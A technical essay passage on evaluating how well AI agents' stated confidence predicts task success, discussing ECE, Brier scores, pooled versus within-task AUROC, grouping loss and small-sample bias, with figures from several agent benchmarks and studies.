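The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the improvement on GAIA comes from more accurate confidence, because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The most successful agent on GAIA succeeds on 79.2% of its attempts and has an ECE of 0.21. It could get that ECE by stating 100% confidence every time or 58% every time. Either would also give a Brier score of 0.21, close to the published 0.20. Reporting each agent's mean stated confidence as well would show whether it was overconfident or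 underconfident on average.

These limits are sometimes tight enough to compare agents' mean confidence. Comparing Princeton University's averages over both benchmarks with the results for each benchmark identifies two of the GAIA agents as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 33.2% of attempts with an ECE of 0.19, so its mean confidence was at most 0.52. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 62.8% with an ECE of 0.12, so its mean confidence was at least 0.51. GPT-5.5 was therefore probably more confident as well as much more successful, and lower confidence almost certainly doesn't explain its better calibration. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.76 compared with 0.80.

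That small drop fits the wider pattern on GAIA, where the three most successful agents have an average AUROC of 0.64 and the ten that succeed on less than 55% of attempts average 0.74. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended web tasks make difficulty hard to anticipate, whereas simulated customers in τ-bench give feedback. This could explain why the two benchmarks differ, but not why discrimination got worse over time on GAIA. Another possibility is that better agents now solve the tasks whose difficulty is obvious, leaving failures that look like successes, so AUROC could fall even if agents have not become worse at judging their own work.

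The original GAIA results are also flawed because agents had three ways to reach the answers, including a file that contained the correct answer and copies of the benchmark online. Princeton University closed these leaks for the final version of the study. An agent that finds a leaked answer has good reason to be confident, so the leaks may have affected calibration and discrimination as well as success rates. The final version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall on GAIA than their predecessors.

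### Asking coding agents before, during and after

Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) compare agents in more detail by reporting the direction of the errors. They randomly drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%. Fresh agents running on each model then estimated that model's chance of success at several points.

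| Model | When asked | Gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| | Three-quarters through | 0.12 | 0.19 | not given | 0.53 |
| | After | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | Three-quarters through | 0.45 | 0.54 | not given | 0.64 |
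| | After | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| | Three-quarters through | −0.10 | 0.21 | not given | 0.52 |
| | After | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

After the work was done, Gemini's reviewers predicted 77% success on average and GPT's predicted 73%. The gap between predicted and actual success is about 17 points larger for Gemini, which makes it the more overconfident model by definition. But 13 of those points come from its lower success rate and only 4 from its higher confidence.

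Success rates also affect Brier scores. Claude's best Brier score is 0.26 and GPT's is 0.31, but most of the difference disappears in the corresponding skill scores, which are −0.32 and −0.36. All nine skill scores calculated from the table are negative, which means that always stating the model's success rate would have given a better Brier score than any of these sets of estimates.

For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews afterwards, although the agents making them had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For Claude, the 95% intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 for the earlier estimates and 0.42 to 0.67 for the reviews. For GPT, the area under the precision-recall curve is also higher for the earlier estimates, at 0.52 compared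 with 0.42. GPT's chance level is apparently 0.35, with success as the target class, since successes are the rarer outcome in this experiment. Gemini's areas of 0.21 to 0.27 are close to its chance level of 0.22.

Confidence usually fell during the work, on 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. It fell by about as much on attempts that went on to succeed as on those that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successful attempts (by 0.46) than on failed ones (by 0.38).

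### A lower number or new information

These agents fail at most tasks, so lowering their confidence tends to improve their calibration. Asking reviewers to look for bugs lowered the ECE for all three models, but the reviewers may not have become any better at telling which changes were wrong.

Suppose the agent in the running example gets one of two new prompts. Prompt A makes it subtract 0.3 from every confidence it reports. Prompt B makes it notice a problem on tasks 6 to 10 and lower its confidence on those tasks from 0.9 to 0.3, without changing its other reports.

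| | Original | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean drop on successes | | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean drop on failures | | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| ECE | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.678 | 0.678 | 0.933 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.081 |

Prompt A has a much lower ECE than prompt B, but it adds no information, and anyone with a record of past attempts could have made the same subtraction. Prompt B separates the tasks that the agent always solves from those it never solves, which recalibration can't do.

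To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator first compares the average drop in confidence on successes with the drop on failures. Equal drops suggest a uniform shift, and a larger drop on failures suggests new information. Unequal drops can also come from rescaling, so the evaluator then compares AUROC. If the agent halved every confidence it reported, its average would fall by 0.41 on successes and 0.35 on failures, but the order of the reports, and therefore AUROC, would stay the same. Finally, the evaluator recalibrates both sets of reports on separate data and compares their Brier scores.

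Kaddour and colleagues made the first two comparisons between ordinary reviews and reviews that looked for bugs.

| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | *p*-value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

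(The *p*-value is the chance of a difference between the two drops at least this large if there were no real difference.)

For GPT, the change looks like a uniform shift. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the failures than on the successes and AUROC rose, which suggests that looking for bugs helped them tell the two apart. But with 22 and 27 successes, differences of this size could be due to chance.

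Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, which reduced their ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 when GPT was prompted to look for bugs. They take this to confirm that the new prompt added nothing that recalibration couldn't recover. But they don't say whether they fitted the curve on separate attempts. Fitting it on the attempts being scored would automatically make the mean confidence match the success rate. On a fresh set of 100 tasks, even a forecaster who always gave the true success rate of 35% would have an average ECE of about 0.04 by chance.

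Even with properly fitted recalibration, an ECE of 0.01 wouldn't show that the prompt added no information, because Platt scaling can bring almost any reports close to an ECE of 0, including useless ones. Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated only one of the two sets they compared. The equal drops and the unchanged AUROC are better evidence of that. Looking for bugs took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 per task, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for an ordinary review. If the prompt only lowers the numbers, recalibration has the same effect at almost no cost.

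The estimates made during the work show that ECE can be misleading in this situation. GPT's lowest ECE in the experiment, 0.19, came three-quarters of the way through the work, when its AUROC was 0.53. Claude's lowest, also 0.19, came at the halfway point, when its AUROC was 0.52. Both agents had become more pessimistic about work that usually failed, and almost any increase in pessimism would have lowered their ECE, even if it didn't help distinguish successes from failures.

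Kaddour and colleagues also combined the estimates made before and after the work. Taking the lower estimate gave GPT an ECE of 0.32, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary review, while AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.57. They say the lower estimate is usually right when the two disagree, but this is to be expected when about two-thirds of attempts fail. Taking the higher estimate raised the ECE to 0.44 and gave GPT its best AUROC, 0.68. If that advantage held up on more tasks, the higher estimate would be the better choice for anyone able to recalibrate it, even though it had the worst ECE of the methods tried with GPT.

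## Calibration that holds on average but fails on single tasks

After recalibration, the agent in the running example has an ECE of 0. It gives each of tasks 1 to 10 a 50% chance of success, and half of its attempts at those tasks succeed. But it always solves tasks 1 to 5 and never solves tasks 6 to 10, so its estimate for each task is off by 50 percentage points.

### The gap on each task

With several attempts at each task, an evaluator can compare the stated confidence with the success rate task by task.

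| Tasks | Recalibrated confidence | Success rate on each task | Gap on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6–10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 13–14 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 15–16 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 17 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 18–20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Mean over 20 tasks** | | | **0.36** |

ECE misses these gaps because tasks that go better than stated cancel out tasks that go worse at the same confidence level.

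The Brier score does register them. If the agent states confidence *c* on every attempt at a task and succeeds at a rate *ȳ*, its mean squared error on that task is

(*c* − *ȳ*)² + *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*).

The left-hand term is the squared gap. The right-hand term measures how much the outcome varies between attempts, which a forecast that gives each task a single number cannot predict. Over the 20 tasks, the terms average 0.158 and 0.048, which add up to the recalibrated Brier score of 0.206.

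Part of the measured gap is luck, because five attempts give only a rough success rate. Suppose a task has a true 50% chance of success and the agent says exactly 0.5. Five attempts can't produce a success rate of 50%, and the measured gap will average 0.19 even though the agent is right. With *k* independent attempts per task, luck inflates the squared gap by an amount that *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)/(*k* − 1) estimates correctly on average. In the example this is 0.048/4 = 0.012. Moving it from one term to the other gives

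0.206 = 0.146 + 0.060,

so nearly all of the squared gap remains. There is no equally simple correction for the mean absolute gap of 0.36, which is a reason to publish the squared version.

The correction works on average over many tasks but can be badly wrong for a single task. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). When that happens, the correction for that task is zero because the five outcomes don't vary. Some of the tasks that the agent "never" solves in the example could be like this.

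### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2023), in *Beyond Calibration*, study the error that comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different chances of success. The name for this error is *grouping loss*. For the original reports in the running example, the Brier score has three parts:

0.352 = 0.146 (miscalibration) + 0.146 (grouping loss) + 0.060 (variation between attempts).

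Recalibration removes only the miscalibration. To reduce the grouping loss, the agent would have to give different confidence levels to tasks that it now rates the same.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show how to estimate grouping loss without repeated attempts. Their method sorts cases with the same stated confidence into regions by their features and compares the regions' success rates. The result is a lower bound, because each region may still mix easy and hard cases. They found grouping loss in image and language classifiers, especially on data unlike the training data. An evaluator of coding agents could sort attempts by repository or programming language in the same way.

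The 0.146 in the example is probably a lower bound too, because it is based on the assumption that all five attempts at a task are equally likely to succeed. If attempts succeed more often when the agent runs the tests, part of the remaining 0.060 is also predictable.

### Why one attempt per task is not enough

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once, reports a confidence of 0.5 every time, and succeeds on 50. The agent might have a 50% chance of success on every task, which would make its reports exactly right. Or it might always solve 50 of the tasks and never solve the other 50, which would make its reports off by 0.5 on every task. Both cases fit the same data, so no calculation that uses only the confidences and outcomes can tell them apart. A region-based estimate could help, but only if the evaluator found features that separate the tasks the agent always solves from those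 it never solves.

Two attempts per task are enough to see the difference. If every task is a coin flip, the two outcomes agree half the time, and if the outcomes are fixed, they always agree. More generally, if a task has a true chance *q* of success and the agent states confidence *c* both times, the expected product of the two errors is

E[(*c* − *y*₁)(*c* − *y*₂)] = (*c* − *q*)²,

provided the attempts are independent. Averaging this product over the tasks estimates the mean squared gap without any correction for luck. It shows how large the gaps are overall, but two attempts can't show which tasks have them.

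### Calibration within groups

Between calibration over a whole task set and calibration on every single task, there is calibration within groups of tasks:

Pr(*y* = 1 | *c*, group) = *c*,

for every group and every confidence value that the agent uses in it. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, ask for this in every group of a large collection at once, up to a small tolerance and including groups that overlap. Their algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level at which the stated confidence differs too much from the success rate, shifts the confidence of those cases to match, and repeats. Each shift lowers the mean squared error, so the search has to end.

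Suppose tasks 1 to 5 in the example are small bug fixes and tasks 6 to 10 are database migrations. Recalibrating these groups separately would replace 0.5 with 1 for the bug fixes and 0 for the migrations, and the Brier score would fall from 0.206 to 0.081. The kind of task supplies the missing information, so the agent would not have to learn anything.

The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Suppose an agent always succeeds at fixing bugs in Python and adding features in Java, but always fails at fixing bugs in Java and adding features in Python. If the four kinds of task are equally common and the agent always gives a 0.5 probability of success, it is perfectly calibrated for Python, for Java, for bugs and for features. Yet it is wrong by 0.5 on every task, and the error shows up only in groups defined by both language and kind of work. Evaluators can't fix this by continually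 making the groups smaller, because each group needs enough attempts at each confidence level to give a usable success rate.

Groups can also depend on what happened during the attempt, such as whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit. Calibrating within these groups can give two attempts at the same task different confidence estimates, which groups based on the task description alone never do.

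### Knowing the task and knowing the attempt

An agent's confidence can be high because it is good at this kind of task or because this particular attempt went well. As in the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, an agent can be calibrated and have a high AUROC without ever examining its own work. But someone who reads "90% sure the fix works" will probably assume the 90% is based on the fix itself.

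The AUROC figures in earlier sections are *pooled*. They compare any success with any failure, whichever tasks the two come from. Let *λ* be the share of those pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. Then

pooled AUROC = *λ* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *λ*) × cross-task AUROC.

In the running example, only tasks 11, 12, 13, 14 and 17 have both successes and failures. They supply 4 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 6 = 24 same-task pairs out of 2,304, so *λ* is about 1%:

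0.678 = 0.0104 × 0.5 + 0.9896 × 0.680.

If the agent ordered all 24 of those pairs correctly and nothing else changed, its within-task AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 1, but its pooled AUROC only from 0.678 to 0.683. The problem gets worse as a benchmark includes more tasks, because with *N* tasks and equally many attempts at each, *λ* can't exceed 1/*N*.

A predictor that ignores the attempt can therefore have a high pooled AUROC. Suppose someone rates each attempt in the example by the success rate of the other four attempts at the same task. The pooled AUROC is 0.943, compared with the agent's own 0.678. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, points out that such ratings put every same-task pair in the wrong order. On task 11, the failed attempt gets a rating of 1 because the other four succeeded, while each success gets 0.75. For within-task comparisons, evaluators should instead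 use the task's overall success rate, which makes every same-task pair a tie and gives a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### Predictors that never see the attempt

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to software that predicts during a run whether the agent will fail. The AUROCs published for such predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. The researchers collected recordings of the same agent attempting the same task several times. At most 0.07% of the pairs of runs in their main data sets came from the same agent and task.

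| Recorded runs | What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Failure rate of the agent's other runs at the task | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| | First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| | First 20 turns of the run | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Failure rate of the agent's other runs at the task | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| | First 2 to 20 turns of the run | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
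| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | Difficulty level and domain of the task | 0.826 | 0.500 |
| | Early turns of the run | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

On LiveClawBench, the benchmark creators' task labels predicted failure better than the agent's behaviour did, as measured by pooled AUROC. Adding the whole current run to the record of other runs also improved prediction only slightly, raising pooled AUROC from 0.894 to 0.923 and leaving the Brier score unchanged at 0.103.

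The researchers found the same pattern in their own predictors and in EarlyEval, a released system that they ran on the SWE-rebench data. EarlyEval's pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything. At the end of the run, its pooled AUROC reached 0.77, but its within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58.

The within-task signal grew as runs went on. On a fixed set of SWE-agent runs that all lasted at least ten turns, it rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. It was also stronger for weaker models. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the weakest had a within-task AUROC of 0.832 and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. These values are noisy because the data contain only roughly 60 same-task pairs per model. A weak agent's failures may be easier to see, for example because it repeats the same broken command.

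Most of these results concern the early part of a run, and all of them come from outside predictors. An agent that has finished has seen every test result, so its own claim of success might be better informed. The results show that a predictor can have a high pooled AUROC without knowing anything about the attempt. An agent with a high pooled AUROC may still have that knowledge, since one that checked its work perfectly would score 1 on both measures.

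Differences between agents can inflate pooled scores, just as differences between tasks can. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, pooled the results of 497 agent configurations on 17 benchmarks. A predictor that used each agent's overall ability but treated every task as equally hard had an AUROC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised this to 0.806, although the predictor still couldn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The size of the effect depends on how much the agents differ. On LiveClawBench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.568 using only the model's identity. An AUROC computed over several agents should at least come with one for each agent.

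### The same confound in mathematics

Bulut found the same flaw in attempts to predict, from a model's first few words, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. In a public collection of 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, rating each solution by the other solutions to the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.873, though 92% of the problems had only one other solution. Published AUROCs for probes of models' activations range from 0.79 to 0.95.

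Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which uses the activations after the first four tokens (short pieces of text) to predict whether the final answer will be right. On 128 problems, the rebuilt probe reached a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the published 0.84. The data contained 256 attempts at each problem, so Bulut could also test whether the probe could tell right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem. On the 22 problems with enough of both, the AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed indistinguishable from chance at every point tested up to 512 tokens.

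Training a probe to ignore differences between problems revealed a little attempt-level information that the earlier probe had missed. The new probe reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Three problems accounted for most of the signal, and in two of them the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. Attempt-level prediction can therefore work when failed attempts look different from successful ones.

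With only one attempt at each problem, *λ* is zero and the within-task AUROC is undefined. Bulut suggests comparing against a baseline that uses only the question. In a test planned in advance, with two small models, this baseline scored 0.83, and adding signals from the start of the attempt gave 0.85. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

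### When difficulty is held constant

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) seems at first to find the opposite. Its method, XConf, prompts a model to finish its task, reflect on the solution and state a confidence. XConf then retrieves 50 of the model's past attempts at similar tasks with similar stated confidence, and counts how many succeeded. It shows the model this record, prompts it to state its confidence again, and averages the new number with the historical success rate.

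Zhang and colleagues tested whether XConf was merely predicting difficulty. They measured each question's difficulty by the success rate of three other models, and compared successes and failures only among questions of exactly the same difficulty. XConf's AUROC still averaged 0.79 and was above chance in 35 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The models' ordinary stated confidence scored about 0.05 lower, also well above chance.

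However, each of these pairs comes from two different questions, which were equally hard for other models but may not be for the model under test. Suppose the three other models had done equally well on tasks 1 to 10 of the running example. An agent that reported 1 on tasks 1 to 5 and 0 on tasks 6 to 10 would get a perfect AUROC on the matched pairs, because its reports would match which tasks it can do. This score wouldn't show whether the agent could pick out the one failed attempt at task 11. XConf is good at predicting which tasks a model can do, since it looks up how the model did on similar tasks before. The matching is also coarse if each of the other models answered each question once, because the difficulty score then has only four possible values.

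Timing probably matters as well, since XConf scores finished work, while the monitors and probes above mostly score work that has barely begun. For the agent benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues also list a "pre-hoc" version of XConf, presumably computed before the agent starts. Averaged over the four models, its AUROC is 0.87 on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and 0.82 on AppWorld, compared with 0.95 and 0.86 for the full version. So most of XConf's ability to tell successes from failures seems to be available before the agent starts, and the finished attempt adds some more.

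The findings are therefore compatible. Models' predictions about which tasks they can do appear to contain more information than a general difficulty rating, while outside predictors give little indication early in an attempt of whether it will succeed. It remains unknown how well an agent can judge its own attempt after finishing it. Measuring this would require scoring the agent's final confidence on repeated attempts at the same tasks.

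### Position in the episode

The step number, which can predict success by itself, is a third confound when agents state a confidence at every step. Successful attempts often end early and failed ones run on until the step limit, so late steps belong mostly to failures. Hathidara deals with this by computing four versions of AUROC:

- *Pooled* AUROC compares any step from a successful attempt with any step from a failed one.
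- *Between-task* AUROC replaces each confidence with the task's mean confidence, so that only differences between tasks count.
- *Within-task* AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over tasks.
- *Depth-matched within-task* AUROC also requires the two steps to have the same step number.

(This average counts each task equally, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count each pair equally, so the two within-task figures can differ on the same data.)

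Hathidara applied them to a 7-billion-parameter model playing the household text game ALFWorld live, before and after training with rewards for calibration. The table compares the trained version that had the largest pooled gain in the first three steps with a baseline that uses only the step number.

| AUROC | Step number only | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all steps | 0.817 | 0.740 | 0.777 |
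| Pooled, first three steps | 0.499 | 0.689 | 0.790 |
| Between-task, first three steps | not given | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| Within-task, first three steps | about 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.661 |
| Within-task, all steps | 0.750 | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| Depth-matched within-task, all steps | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.667 |

Across all steps, the step number predicts task success better than the agent's confidence does, both before and after training. The same is true among attempts at a single task, so holding the task fixed doesn't control for differences in attempt length. In the first three steps, the step number is useless, but the agent's confidence is clearly informative.

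In the within-task rows, the rise from 0.606 to 0.661 over the first three steps is misleading because the two figures cover different sets of tasks. A task counts only if the agent both succeeds and fails at it, and 20 tasks met that condition before training and 15 after. On the seven tasks that met it both times, within-task AUROC fell by 0.092, with an interval from −0.262 to 0.062. None of the four calibration rewards met the within-task criterion that Hathidara had set in advance.

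Training helped the agent recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. At the first step, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, depending on the reward, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. ECE also fell, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A reader who saw only ECE and pooled AUROC would have concluded that the agent had become much better at judging its attempts.

Hathidara attributes this to how the agent is trained. The agent attempts each task several times, and the reward compares its confidence with the outcome of each attempt. When all the attempts succeed or all fail, the data doesn't distinguish between them, and training pushes the confidence for the whole task towards the shared outcome. Training on tasks with mixed outcomes would give the agent more reason to learn to tell attempts apart.

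In a second game, TextWorld, within-task AUROC on tasks with both successes and failures before and after training rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three. Hathidara does not credit the calibration reward with this gain, because a control model trained only to write its confidence in the right format had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 over the first three steps, compared with 0.506 for the model trained on calibration.

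The evaluator's choice of when to measure can also leak information about step position. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published predictor that reads the first quarter of each run. It scored 0.63, compared with 0.57 when it read a fixed number of turns of similar length. The first quarter of a longer run is itself longer, so the amount of text reveals the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working. Kaddour and colleagues' estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps could contain the same leak, although their AUROCs were so low that it can't have helped much.

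### When knowing the task is enough

Many users have one result for each of many different tasks and want to know which to check first. They only compare results from different tasks, so pooled AUROC on similar work is the right measure for them. It doesn't matter to them whether confidence is low because that kind of task is hard or because that attempt went wrong, as long as it is low for the results that are wrong.

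Within-task AUROC would mislead the agent's users, because it leaves out every task that the agent always or never solves. In the running example, 35 of the 46 false claims of success come from tasks 6 to 10 and 15 to 16, where every attempt fails. If the agent learned to report failure on all of these tasks, it would spare its users those 35 false claims, but its within-task AUROC would still be 0.5.

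Knowledge of the task is also enough for deciding which tasks to give an agent. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded attempts at 500 coding tasks under a limit of 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53 of them. Choosing tasks by their expected success per token, starting from another model's results and updating along the way, solved 162, close to the 173 that perfect knowledge of each task's success rate would have allowed. (The choice also used each task's average cost from the recorded runs, which an operator wouldn't know for a new task.)

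In the running example, however, the agent's reports don't help a user choose between attempts at the same task. Suppose the user has all five attempts at every task and has to submit one for each. With only the reports to go on, the user can do no better than choose at random, and can expect 7.2 correct submissions. Someone who could always recognise a working attempt would get 10, because ten tasks have at least one success.

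Deciding whether to stop an attempt early also requires a lot of information about that attempt. In the replayed experiments, adding an early-stopping rule to task selection did not increase the number of tasks solved. Simulated monitors had to reach a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with one budget and 0.93 with a smaller one before stopping runs after five turns helped. The real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

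## Small evaluation sets

Agent benchmarks tend to be small because every task needs a working environment and a reliable check. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) used two sets of command-line tasks, one of 100 and one of 89. Kaddour and colleagues sampled 100 coding tasks, and only 26 airline tasks in τ-bench remained after the audit of their answer keys. With so few tasks, chance alone can make a calibrated agent look miscalibrated or give the worse of two agents the better score.

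### Chance raises the ECE

ECE adds up absolute differences, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated agent usually has an ECE above 0 in a finite sample.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent spreads its confidence evenly from 0 to 1 over *N* independent attempts, and the evaluator uses ten bins of equal width. Each bin then holds about *N*/10 attempts. In a bin with mean confidence *c*, the success rate differs from *c* by chance, with a standard deviation of about √(10*c*(1 − *c*)/*N*). The average size of a normally distributed deviation is 0.80 times its standard deviation, and √(*c*(1 − *c*)) averages 0.40 over the ten bins. So

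expected ECE ≈ 0.80 × 0.40 × √(10/*N*) ≈ 1/√*N*.

That gives 0.14 with 50 attempts, 0.10 with 100, 0.07 with 200 and 0.03 with 1,000. With *m* bins instead of ten, the result is multiplied by √(*m*/10), so 15 bins, a common choice, would give about 0.12 with 100 attempts.

Roelofs and colleagues found the same upward bias when they drew a million samples from a simulated, perfectly calibrated image classifier. They also found that the bias shrinks as the true error grows. If an agent is badly overconfident in a bin, chance is about as likely to reduce the measured difference as to increase it. The agent in the running example is overconfident by 0.4 at a confidence of 0.9. That is nearly six standard deviations for 50 independent attempts, so chance has hardly inflated its ECE of 0.38.

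This uneven bias makes differences between well-calibrated agents look smaller. With 100 attempts in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated agent has an average ECE of about 0.10, and an agent that is off by 0.10 in every bin has an average of about 0.13. The measured difference is therefore about 0.03, although the true difference is 0.10.

Using fewer bins reduces the bias but lets errors within a bin cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 pictures. With 15 bins, its calibration error seemed to be about 0.02, but measuring with finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, so no single number suits both 50 attempts and 25,000.

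### Subtracting the bias

For the squared version of the ECE, a simple correction exists. Kumar and colleagues take it from weather forecasting. In each bin with *n* attempts and success rate *ȳ*, it replaces the squared difference with

(*c̄* − *ȳ*)² − *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*)/(*n* − 1).

The subtracted term estimates how much of the squared difference comes from chance. In the running example, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.146 to 0.140. For the calibrated agent with 100 attempts in ten bins, it lowers the average from 0.017 to 0. Individual results will then often be negative, and an evaluator averaging several of them should keep the negative values.

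Kumar and colleagues prove that, without the correction, the number of attempts needed for a usable estimate grows with the number of bins, but with the correction it grows only with the square root of that number.

Ordinary ECE has no such formula, so they estimate its bias by simulation. They repeatedly draw new success rates for each bin from a normal distribution centred on the observed rate, recompute the ECE, and subtract the average increase from the original value. On two image data sets, the corrected values were much closer to the truth, especially with small samples or many bins. They describe the method as a heuristic, and it works least well where the bias is largest. For a perfectly calibrated agent, the simulation adds noise to success rates that are already noisy, which raises the average ECE by a factor of about √2. Subtracting that increase removes only about 40% of the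 bias, so an ECE of 0.10 would become about 0.06.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the squared-error correction with their own method for choosing the number of equal-mass bins. Their method was less biased on realistic, miscalibrated classifiers, particularly in small samples, but the correction was less biased when calibration was perfect.

### Testing calibration by simulation

Often the evaluator only needs to know whether a calibrated agent could plausibly have produced the observed ECE. A simulation can answer this for any set of bins:

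1. Keep the agent's stated confidences.
2. For each attempt, draw a success with a probability equal to the stated confidence.
3. Compute the ECE of the simulated outcomes with the same bins.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as high as the observed one.

If the attempts in the running example were independent, the simulated ECE would average about 0.05 and be below about 0.10 in 95% of simulations, compared with an observed ECE of 0.38.

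The five attempts at each task aren't independent, however. In the extreme case, all five always have the same outcome, so the evaluator should draw one outcome per task. The simulated ECE then averages 0.12. A value of 0.38 would still be very rare, so the agent is clearly miscalibrated.

By the same test, some published ECEs could be due to chance. GPT-5.5, for example, had an ECE of 0.11 on the 26 clean airline tasks. If a perfectly calibrated agent had divided those tasks equally between confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and repeated attempts at a task always had the same outcome, its ECE would average about 0.10. The 0.11 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, though it doesn't establish it.

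In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) build a more powerful test on the same comparison, and argue that anyone claiming improved calibration should first test whether the improvement could be noise. Such tests have limited power in small samples. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues with evenly spread confidence, samples of under 500 reliably revealed only calibration errors above 10 percentage points, and detecting an error of 2 points took a sample of more than 10,000. A benchmark with 100 tasks can show that an agent is badly overconfident, but is too small to establish that one is well calibrated.

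A classical alternative needs no simulation. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic compares the observed number of successes and failures in each bin with the number that the stated confidences imply:

Σ (observed − expected)²/expected.

At 0.9, the agent in the example should have had 45 successes and 5 failures, and it had 25 of each. That bin contributes 20²/45 + 20²/5 = 89, and the total over three bins is 119. A calibrated agent with independent attempts would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. (That limit applies to confidences that nobody fitted to these outcomes.)

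Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that squared ECE is nearly the same as the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, except that it divides by the number of attempts in the bin instead of the expected counts. The difference matters when the stated probability of success is close to 0 or 1. If an agent gives a probability of 0.999 on each of 1,000 attempts and fails 10 of them, its ECE is only 0.009, but its Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic is about 81 because the expected number of failures is 1.

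### Why ordinary error bars fail for ECE

Researchers often compute error bars with the *bootstrap*. They sample the observed attempts with replacement to get a new sample of the same size, recompute the metric, and repeat this many times. They use the middle 95% of the results as a 95% interval.

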